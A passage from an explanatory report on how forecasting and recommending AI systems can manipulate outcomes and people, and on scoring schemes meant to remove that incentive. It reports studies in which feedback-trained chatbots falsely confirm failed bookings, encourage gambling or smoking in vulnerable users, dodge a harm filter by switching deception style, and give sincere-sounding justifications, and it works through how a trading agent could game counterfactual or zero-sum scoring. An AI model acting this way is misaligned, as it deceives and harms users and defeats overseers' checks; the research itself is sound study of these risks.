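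Population-based training improved predictions faster, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and it changed interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The pattern also depended on loyalty changing faster than interests.

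Context swapping barely affected the drift on the simulated news sites. In the unit tests, every copy of the environment rewards the same behaviour, so a program can move between copies without relearning anything. The news sites started with identical users, but each site's recommendations changed its users differently. A program that had learned to serve sports fans might move to a site where most of the remaining readers wanted politics. Krueger and colleagues think this made the method unsuitable. When they used it without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning.

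Drift may also continue because swapping removes only the reward for investing in particular users. If population-based training increases drift partly because better predictors show people more of what they already like, swapping wouldn't stop that part of the drift. The comparison at equal accuracy counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Penalising changes in taste

How much a recommender can gain by changing people depends on how their tastes respond. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people come to like a thing more if they already like it a little, and less if they already dislike it. Let a be a person's liking for folk music, on a scale from −1 to 1, and η the strength of the effect. After t recommendations of the same folk song, the new liking aₜ satisfies

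1/aₜ² − 1 = (1/a² − 1)/(1 + η)²ᵗ

If liking starts at 0.1 and η is 0.1, liking reaches 0.25 after 10 recommendations, 0.56 after 20 and 0.90 after 32. The recommender doesn't need to find the person's favourite. It can pick almost anything the person doesn't dislike and keep recommending it, so Dean and Morgenstern call maximising ratings "almost trivial" in this model. They design a mix of content whose effects on taste roughly cancel out, which keeps tastes close to where they began. Real people get bored, which would make recommending the same song repeatedly less effective.

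Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies estimate how a recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it. A model trained on records of what past users saw and chose infers each user's tastes at every step, using an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. It can then simulate how the same users' tastes would change under an unreleased recommender.

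A company also has to decide which changes to avoid. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe" paths for users' tastes, rather than trying to define a bad change, and penalise the recommender for leading users far from either. On one path, users keep the tastes they started with. On the other, their tastes develop as they would if the system recommended things at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The recommender's reward gives equal weight to how much users like the content now, how much they would have liked it with their original tastes, and how much they would have liked it after random recommendations.

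The test used simulated users whose tastes gradually move towards whatever they expect the system to offer. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The table compares recommenders that consider only the next choice with recommenders that plan for total engagement over ten steps.

| Recommender | Value under current tastes | Value under original tastes | Value under tastes after random recommendations | Sum |
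|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding. Without the penalty, planning produced the most engagement by steering users into one small region of possible tastes. With their original tastes, those users would have found the content worthless. The recommender that considered only the next choice moved users in the same direction, though less far, so a system can change people without any incentive to plan for it.

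The penalty reduced the planner's engagement by about 30%. The penalised planner was trained to maximise the sum, so the sum's rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks. It is more useful to know that the method still worked when the researchers trained the planner on users simulated by their learned model. This planner's sum was 15.52 when they tested it on the "true" simulated users.

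The learned model was less reliable for evaluating planners. When the researchers trained the planner on those modelled users without a penalty, the model estimated the planner's sum at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised planner higher, so it could help a company choose between the two. But a company that used it to decide whether a recommender was safe enough to release could badly underestimate the harm. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation was rewarded, and that real tastes would be harder to model.

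People sometimes want a recommender to change their preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of someone who dislikes mushrooms but wishes they didn't. A recommender that gradually taught this person to enjoy mushrooms would move them away from both safe paths, so the penalty would discourage it. Ashton and Franklin argue that the system has to learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences, perhaps by asking users before showing them something likely to change their preferences. But they concede that a recommender could then try to change the meta-preferences too.

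Philosophers still debate which changes in people are legitimate, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Hiding the incentive avoids part of the problem, because a system that gains nothing from changing people also has no reason to stop them from changing. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to an incentive to preserve tastes, since good arguments also change people's minds. The penalty in Carroll and colleagues' design does create an incentive to keep people near a particular path, which somebody has to choose.

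### How far a ranking moves clicks

Simulations can't show how much influence real platforms have. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced a measure of this influence, called performative power, which is the largest average change in users' outcomes that a platform could cause by switching to another algorithm. The paper applied the measure to an earlier study of search advertisements, in which an advertisement in the top slot got about 21% more clicks than it would have in the slot below.

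In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on ordinary Google search results. They couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results before the user saw them. For each search, the extension randomly chose to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or combine the hiding with a swap. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Someone who repeated a search got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

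The 85 participants used the extension for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers discarded data from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and from searches where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks. Moving it down one place reduced its share to 24%, a loss of about 44% of its traffic. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On pages that normally had a shopping box, advertisements, the box and a one-place demotion together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%, though these pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

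In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. If a search engine wrongly predicted that its second-best result would be the most popular and put it first, the clicks would appear to confirm the prediction. A program that learned from those clicks without allowing for position would be unlikely to correct the mistake. Google's ranking was still informative, because its first choice drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed there.

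Random assignment makes this strong evidence that position affects clicks. The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted by email, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a move of two places. The experiment measured only clicks, so it gives no evidence that people's tastes changed, which is the slower effect that Krueger and Carroll's simulations assume.

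### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot influences users through what it writes, and many chatbots let users rate replies. If a developer trains the chatbot on those ratings, its reward depends on them. Training then favors replies that earned good ratings, even if the chatbot never states a forecast of the rating.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model learns from such training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, then started the next round with the updated model.

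In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event. The chatbot could call a booking tool, but it always returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it continued as if it had never tried to book, or discouraged the user from going, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

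The false confirmations are deceptive claims, since the error message was in the text the chatbot had just received. The chatbot also had an action channel, the booking tool, but the researchers had set it to fail every time. The error message included an instruction not to suggest making a booking after an error, which may have ruled out an honest offer to try again. With a working tool, the chatbot could have earned good ratings by doing what the user asked, so the experiment can't show how often it would lie if it had that choice.

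Another setting imitated therapy. Users described problems such as gambling, smoking or violent impulses, and "gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the behavior in those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist. The effect persisted in a version that didn't tell the model they were gullible.

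An invented example shows why such targeting pays. Suppose encouragement earns a rating of 9 from gameable users and 2 from others, while sound advice earns 5 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.94 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by 0.08, so a developer watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice it. The model can still learn to do it because it is trained on individual conversations. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal it either. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

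The therapy conversations lasted only one exchange, so the chatbot didn't need to plan ahead. In Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, learning only from the current score kept a program from manipulating because the benefit of manipulation came a step later. But a chatbot's user reads the reply before rating it, so the influence and the reward occur in the same step, and shortening the program's horizon doesn't separate them.

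Williams and colleagues also tried to stop the harmful behaviour during training. Adding examples from safety datasets had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot changed how it deceived users. It stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and more often talked users out of booking. The filter could detect a lie more easily than a discouraging suggestion about the weather. Byrd's detector had a similar limit, since it could discourage only the kinds of spoofing it detected.

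When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified encouraging gameable users as good for their well-being. It sometimes also described deceiving them for their own benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces an answer, so these passages are weak evidence of intent. But they suggest that a developer who reads a model's reasoning may find a sincere-sounding excuse instead of a plan to get better ratings.

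The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided what the users would reward. If simulated users give high ratings when a model encourages them to gamble, a training method that works will teach the model to do so. The more surprising findings are that the model learned this within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training, and that it could single out such a small group. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. No real users took part, but Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects, with lower stakes, when people rated a model's answers.

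### Winning sales, votes and attention

Instead of training a model on ratings from the people who chat with it, a company may train it on whether its messages sell products or attract followers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of training with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

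For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose the one they preferred. One form of training taught the model to imitate the messages that the majority chose. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, whereas the researchers who simulated traders instructed them to manipulate a market.

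They then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new examples per task. Two equally persuasive models would each win half the time. With text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of sales contests, 53.0% of election contests and 57.5% of social media contests. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. GPT-4o judged whether each message was harmful, and the next table gives the results for text feedback.

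| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

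El and Zou report many of these changes as percentage increases, which can make them sound larger. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, a substantial increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. But the 40% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation of products was from about 9 pitches to 13, which could easily be chance. Populist rhetoric also differs from false claims, and El and Zou acknowledge that it can reflect real public feeling.

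The figures don't always fit the bargain in the paper's title, competitive success in exchange for honesty. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The win rate of its sales pitches rose by almost six points, while misrepresentation rose by only a third of a point. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would explain about a twentieth of the gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing.

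El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often, but the increase in harm was less consistent. Across both models and both forms of training, harm rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 of 20 with the original audience. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased in every case, while disinformation in elections did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

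The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Participants compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training on text feedback, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. That preference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But the test covered only one model and one task, and didn't examine whether people preferred the misleading descriptions.

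The simulated audience also had no reliable way to check a claim. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. In training, an invented detail could make a message more appealing without risking a complaint or a returned product. El and Zou suggest that training on real people's reactions might produce less misinformation, because people can use outside knowledge and punish claims they find false.

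That protection would depend on who checks the claims. El and Zou expect that AI agents may increasingly shop on people's behalf, reading descriptions that sellers' models have written. A seller could then train its model against simulated customers much like the agents that will buy, and easily test which claims those agents fail to check.

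## Proposals for removing the incentive

Checking a forecaster's claims can catch false ones but not self-fulfilling ones, because those come true. Several researchers have therefore tried to change the reward so that a forecaster gains nothing from influencing the outcome. They mostly assumed that the forecaster can only speak, so much of what they proved does not apply to one that can also trade.

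### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle". After the oracle gives its answer, a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. If the draw hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens, so it is rewarded only for answers that influenced nobody.

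Suppose the firm hides the share program's forecast in a random 5% of weeks and scores the program only in those weeks. When the forecast is hidden, the share has a 60% chance of closing above $100. A forecast of 60% earns an average score of 0.52 in the hidden weeks, or 0.026 over all weeks. A forecast of 80%, the best one in the opening example, now averages only 0.44 in the hidden weeks, because no readers buy the share and make the forecast more accurate. The program therefore scores best by reporting the chance that the share would close above $100 if nobody saw its forecast.

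Everitt and colleagues draw this design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the unread copy, so the answer can't affect the reward through people's reactions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hidden rounds happen only inside the oracle's planning. The firm would then never have to withhold a real forecast, but it would depend on the oracle's model of what happens without a forecast.

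The drawback is that the published forecasts are usually wrong. In the opening example, publishing 60% raises the true chance to 63.3%. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When people did see it, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when they were public. Their formula implies that even a network that perfectly predicted the profits without publication would have a typical error of about 4.4 when its predictions were public. An accurate public prediction for the company in the example is 10.5, but this training never leads the network to predict that.

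For some questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. Someone asking about a coming danger wants to hear what will happen if nobody acts on the warning, and hopes the published answer turns out to be wrong.

The design also limits what people can ask and how fast the oracle learns. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, people must give the treatment even in rounds where the answer is hidden, because only those rounds are scored. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question whenever the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. A system that makes weekly forecasts and learns from only 5% of them gets two or three scored examples a year.

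Suppose the program has a trading account but is still rewarded only for accuracy. By selling shares on Thursday, it can cut the chance of a higher close from 60% to 10%. If it then forecasts 10%, its average score in hidden weeks rises from 0.52 to 0.82, because the sale moves the price even when nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers, so their argument doesn't cover this case.

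If the program has to sell before it knows whether the week is hidden, it gains an average of 0.015 a week (5% of 0.30), so a modest trading cost would deter it. If it can find out first, perhaps by checking whether the forecast has appeared on the firm's website, it can sell only in hidden weeks and gain the full 0.30 each time. If the firm multiplied the payment by 20 because so few weeks are scored, it would also multiply the reward for manipulation.

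Hidden scoring can increase overstatement if the firm also rewards trading profit. Suppose the program holds 1,000 shares, each percentage point on its published forecast raises the price by one cent, and the firm pays $1,000 per unit of score. Under ordinary scoring, overstating the chance by d costs $2,000 × d² and adds $1,000 × d to the value of the shares. Leaving aside the forecast's effect on its own score, the program does best at d = 0.25, so it announces 85% instead of 60%. With hidden scoring, the expected penalty falls to $100 × d², but the expected trading gain falls only to $950 × d, so the program announces 100%. Multiplying the hidden-week payment by 20 reduces the overstatement to about 24 points, close to the 25 points under ordinary scoring.

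### Training that takes the outcome as given

A developer can also keep the same scoring and change how the program learns from it. Gradient descent adjusts an output based on how a small change to it would affect the score.

In the earlier example with a fixed point at 70% and a slope of α, the effect of raising the forecast slightly was

4(f(p) − p) + 2α(2p − 1)

The α term is the gain from making the outcome more predictable. A *stop-gradient* treats a quantity as a constant when gradients are calculated. If the developer applies one to the true chance f(p), the α term disappears and only 4(f(p) − p) remains, which is zero only when the forecast is accurate.

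Suppose α = 0.2 and the program starts at 50%, moving by a tenth of this amount each round. It reaches 56.4% after the first round and 69.6% after ten. If the part containing α had been left in, it would have continued to 76.7%.

Treutlein and Hudson prove that this kind of training converges to a fixed point if the response function has a slope below one at that point, training starts close enough to it, and the steps are small enough.

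Treutlein and Hudson also describe the method as a game between two parts of one system. One part chooses the forecast that scores best given the system's belief about the event, and the other keeps the belief correct given the forecast. When neither part can gain by changing its choice alone, the forecast is a fixed point. But if the forecasting part moves first and anticipates how the belief will respond, it chooses the exaggerated forecast again.

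As the bank-run example showed, this training doesn't favor good fixed points over bad ones. In that example, the slope of the response function is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%, so training moves the forecast away from 60% and towards one of the other two. A program that starts at 59% ends up forecasting a 10% chance of a run, and one that starts at 61% ends up at 90%.

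Companies may also have a commercial reason to abandon the method. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that when a model influences its data strongly enough, the stable model can perform worst of all, by an arbitrarily large margin. The stop-gradient can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Treutlein and Hudson point out that some reinforcement-learning methods estimate how each forecast affects the final score, including through the reactions it causes. Selecting training settings by total score, as population-based training does, can have the same effect.

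A market can weaken the incentive without a stop-gradient by making each forecaster's influence small. Treutlein and Hudson consider a market in which the traders' weighted average forecast affects the outcome and each trader is scored with a proper scoring rule. The limit on each trader's inaccuracy is proportional to that trader's weight. Under the quadratic rule with a slope of 0.2, a lone forecaster can be off by up to 10 percentage points, but a trader with 1% of the weight can be off by only 0.1 points. This guarantee covers only influence through the forecast, so an employee with 1% of the weight in a market on a product launch may still be able to delay the launch alone.

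Letting the agent act can bring back the incentive that the stop-gradient removed. Suppose the share program can also buy shares, and the firm uses the accuracy score to train its purchases. Buying enough to raise the chance of a higher close from 70% to 80% lifts an honest forecaster's average score from 0.58 to 0.68, so the program learns to buy. The stop-gradient still keeps the forecast accurate, so the program correctly predicts a price it has manipulated.

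The developer can't fix this by putting a stop-gradient on the purchases too. A purchase affects the accuracy score only through the price, so a program that takes the price as given can't learn when to buy. It therefore matters which reward trains which output. If the developer trains the forecast only on accuracy and the trades only on profit, the forecast can stay accurate. If the developer trains both by reinforcement learning on the total reward, the program can learn to slant its forecast to help its trades.

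### Making forecasters compete

Another way to remove the reward for predictability is to pay it to two forecasters and subtract one payment from the other. Call the programs A and B, with forecasts a and b, and let q be the true chance of the event. Under the quadratic rule, A's average score is 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(a − q)², and B's has the same form. If A's reward is its own score minus B's, it averages

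2(b − q)² − 2(a − q)²

The term 2q(1 − q), which rewarded predictable outcomes, is the same for both programs and cancels, so A now gains only by being more accurate than B. If both report honestly, each scores zero on average, whether the event is certain or has a 50% chance of happening.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) applies this *zero-sum scoring* to decisions. In one example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without that care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for them can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% brings care that lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, which leaves them without care.

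The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the better option. A single forecaster still gains by lying. If both forecasts are honest, the hospital provides the extra care and the forecaster's score averages 0.68. If the forecaster says 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital provides none and the score averages 0.82. The hospital doesn't discover the lie because it never provides the care that would test the 95% forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can guarantee the best choice unless the rule favours some outcomes over others.

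With zero-sum scoring, the hospital asks two forecasters and believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If A claims that patients have a 95% chance of dying with extra care and B says 20%, the hospital gives the care, and B beats A by 2 × 0.75² = 1.125. If both lie, either can gain by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that when two or more forecasters all know the true chances, every equilibrium leads to the decision maker's preferred option and an honest forecast of its results. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum rules can do this without favouring particular outcomes, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

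The options still need detailed descriptions. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecaster can still influence which dish the diner orders. Detail makes the list of options longer, but Hudson shows that the diner can repeatedly divide it in half and ask which half is better, so ten comparisons would be enough for 1,024 options.

Zero-sum scoring can also remove the incentive to distort a single public forecast. Suppose A publishes its forecast and B then makes a private one. B can report the true chance f(a), so A does best by publishing a fixed point and earning zero. In the example with a fixed point at 70%, announcing 76.7% would lower A's score by about 0.006. In the bank-run example, A would have no reason to prefer either a 90% or a 10% chance of a run. Depositors could choose between the two only if they had forecasts for different responses.

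Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision maker with random preferences mostly chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson had the training take into account how each forecast would change the decision, the opposite of a stop-gradient, so that ordinary training would reward manipulation.

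The ordinary model became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models with zero-sum scoring kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the decision maker did better. In one version of zero-sum scoring, the model competed against an identical copy. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts.

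Hudson also retrained a model that had already learned to manipulate. The version of training with slightly different forecasts removed more of the manipulation than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision, a statistically significant difference. The results changed little in any of five variations, including a different scoring rule and more than two forecasters. This is good evidence that the incentive works as the theory predicts, but the forecasters always came from the same model and so had nearly the same information.

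The cancellation depends on A and B having the same information. Suppose B knows nothing and always says 50%. B's average score is then 0.5 whatever the true chance, so subtracting it from A's score leaves all of A's incentive to make the outcome predictable. *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a post about the same project, describes a long search for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information. Its author is now sceptical that one exists. Two copies of one model might help if each copy treats the other's forecast as something it can't control.

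An agent that can act has private information about its own plans. Suppose A and B both initially expect a 60% chance of a higher close, but only A can trade. A secretly sells, which cuts the chance to 10%, and then forecasts 10%, while B still forecasts 60%. A's reward is 2 × 0.5² = 0.50. Under ordinary scoring, the same sale would have raised A's score by only 0.30.

Competition also changes the incentive from making the outcome more certain, which ordinary scoring rewards, to making it different from what B expects. Suppose a product has a 90% chance of shipping on time. An employee who cuts that to 10% gains nothing under ordinary scoring, because a 10% chance is as predictable as a 90% chance. Under zero-sum scoring, if a rival forecaster still says 90%, the employee gains 2 × 0.8² = 1.28.

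A commenter on the post described a similar case in which a forecaster bribes the favourite in an election to drop out and bets on the opponent. The reply was that forecasters who can influence the world could do this, but that by default predictive models can only make predictions. That default no longer holds for agents that trade or send messages.

If B knew about the sale, it would also say 10%, and A would gain nothing. Making B an identical copy of A would not be enough, because A could toss a coin in private and sell only on heads. B's best forecast would then be 35%, halfway between 10% and 60%, and A would beat it by 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 whichever way the coin fell. The firm would have to let B see A's orders and random choices as well as A's design.

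Subtracting B's forecasting score does not offset A's trading profit. If A holds 1,000 shares and B holds none, a one-dollar rise in the share price still earns A $1,000. The firm could also subtract the profit on an identical holding given to B, but A would then have no reason to trade well.

### Letting one system speak and another act

The firm could also divide the work between two programs, one that publishes forecasts and commentary and one that trades, each with its own reward. Banks have long tried to separate their research departments from the departments that profit from what the research recommends.

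In the small model of trading and posting, a single program earns x(d + bm) − x²/2 − m²/2 from x shares and posts with slant m, where b measures the audience's response. If a separate speaker instead bears the cost of slanted posts and gets nothing from the trades, it chooses no slant. With d = 1 and b = 0.9, the trader then buys 1 share instead of 5.26, and the profit falls from 2.63 to 0.50.

If the firm pays the speaker a bonus equal to a share s of the trading gains, x(d + bm), without reducing the trader's own reward, the speaker's best slant is m = sbx. The trader still chooses x = d + bm, and together these give x = d/(1 − sb²).

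| Speaker's bonus, as a share of trading gains | Slant of posts | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 4.74 | 5.26 |

A small bonus does little damage here, but a bonus of 100% produces the same manipulation as a single program with both channels. Each program only has to learn what increases its own reward, given what the other does, so they can produce this manipulation without exchanging messages or agreeing on a plan.

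The best-known test of separation is a 2003 settlement between ten large investment banks and US regulators over biased share research. The banks had to separate the analysts who rated companies from the bankers who arranged deals with those companies, and stop basing the analysts' pay on revenue from the deals. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that afterwards, analysts whose bank had ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but they remained reluctant to publish negative recommendations.

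This is encouraging, but other rules on research changed at about the same time, so the separation may not explain all of the improvement. The reform separated research from deal-making, not from trading. It also changed analysts' pay as well as whom they could talk to, so it doesn't show that a barrier between departments would work if both still shared in the same profits.

Separate agents can also come to share rewards without a bonus. In the MOON scheme, for example, the whale and the promoter both held the token. Selection can have a similar effect. If the firm runs several pairs of speakers and traders and keeps the most profitable pair, it selects speakers whose posts happen to help their traders. Regularly changing the partners, much as context swapping moves programs between environments, might weaken that link.

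Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a related failure in their second design, which limits an oracle to a list of short answers that people consider safe. Suppose any answer of up to five bits is safe, but a question needs ten. The firm could ask two oracles for five bits each. Neither oracle gains by helping the other if the firm can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if the firm can score only the complete answer, the oracles share a reward and could each supply half of a dangerous message.

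Even with fully separate rewards, a speaker rewarded for accuracy has the same incentive to exaggerate as a lone forecaster. A trader that follows the speaker's forecasts strengthens this incentive. In the example with a fixed point at 70%, suppose the trader's orders raise the slope of the response function from 0.2 to 0.4. Under the quadratic rule, the speaker's best forecast then rises from 77% to 100%. The effect that Shore measured on company earnings likewise came from forecasters outside the company. The firm could stop its trader from reading the forecasts, but they would then lose much of their purpose.

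None of these four proposals makes the outcome itself harder to change, whereas settling the Bitcoin contract on an average price did. The table shows how well each proposal works when the agent can only speak, when it can act but nobody else sees its forecast, and when it can both speak and act. Conclusions marked "Reasoning" rest on this report's own calculations and arguments, not on a published proof or experiment.

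| Proposal | Speech alone | Action alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual scoring | Influencing readers earns nothing (proved; tested in a simulation) | Changing the outcome pays in hidden rounds (reasoning) | Changing the outcome still pays, and a reward for trading profit can make false forecasts more attractive than before (reasoning) |
| Stop-gradient training | Forecasts settle at a fixed point, which may be a bad one (proved for small steps from a nearby start) | Actions trained on the score make the outcome more predictable (reasoning) | Forecasts can be accurate about a manipulated outcome, or misleading if profit also trains them (reasoning) |
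| Zero-sum scoring | Making the outcome predictable earns nothing if the forecasters know the same things (proved; tested in a simulation) | Secretly changing the outcome pays when it surprises the rival (reasoning) | Surprising the rival still pays, and trading profit doesn't cancel (reasoning) |
| Separate speaker and trader | A speaker paid for accuracy still exaggerates (proved) | The trader can still manipulate prices through its orders (tested in simulations) | Slanting posts to help the trades earns nothing unless the two share a reward (reasoning, with partial evidence from banks) |
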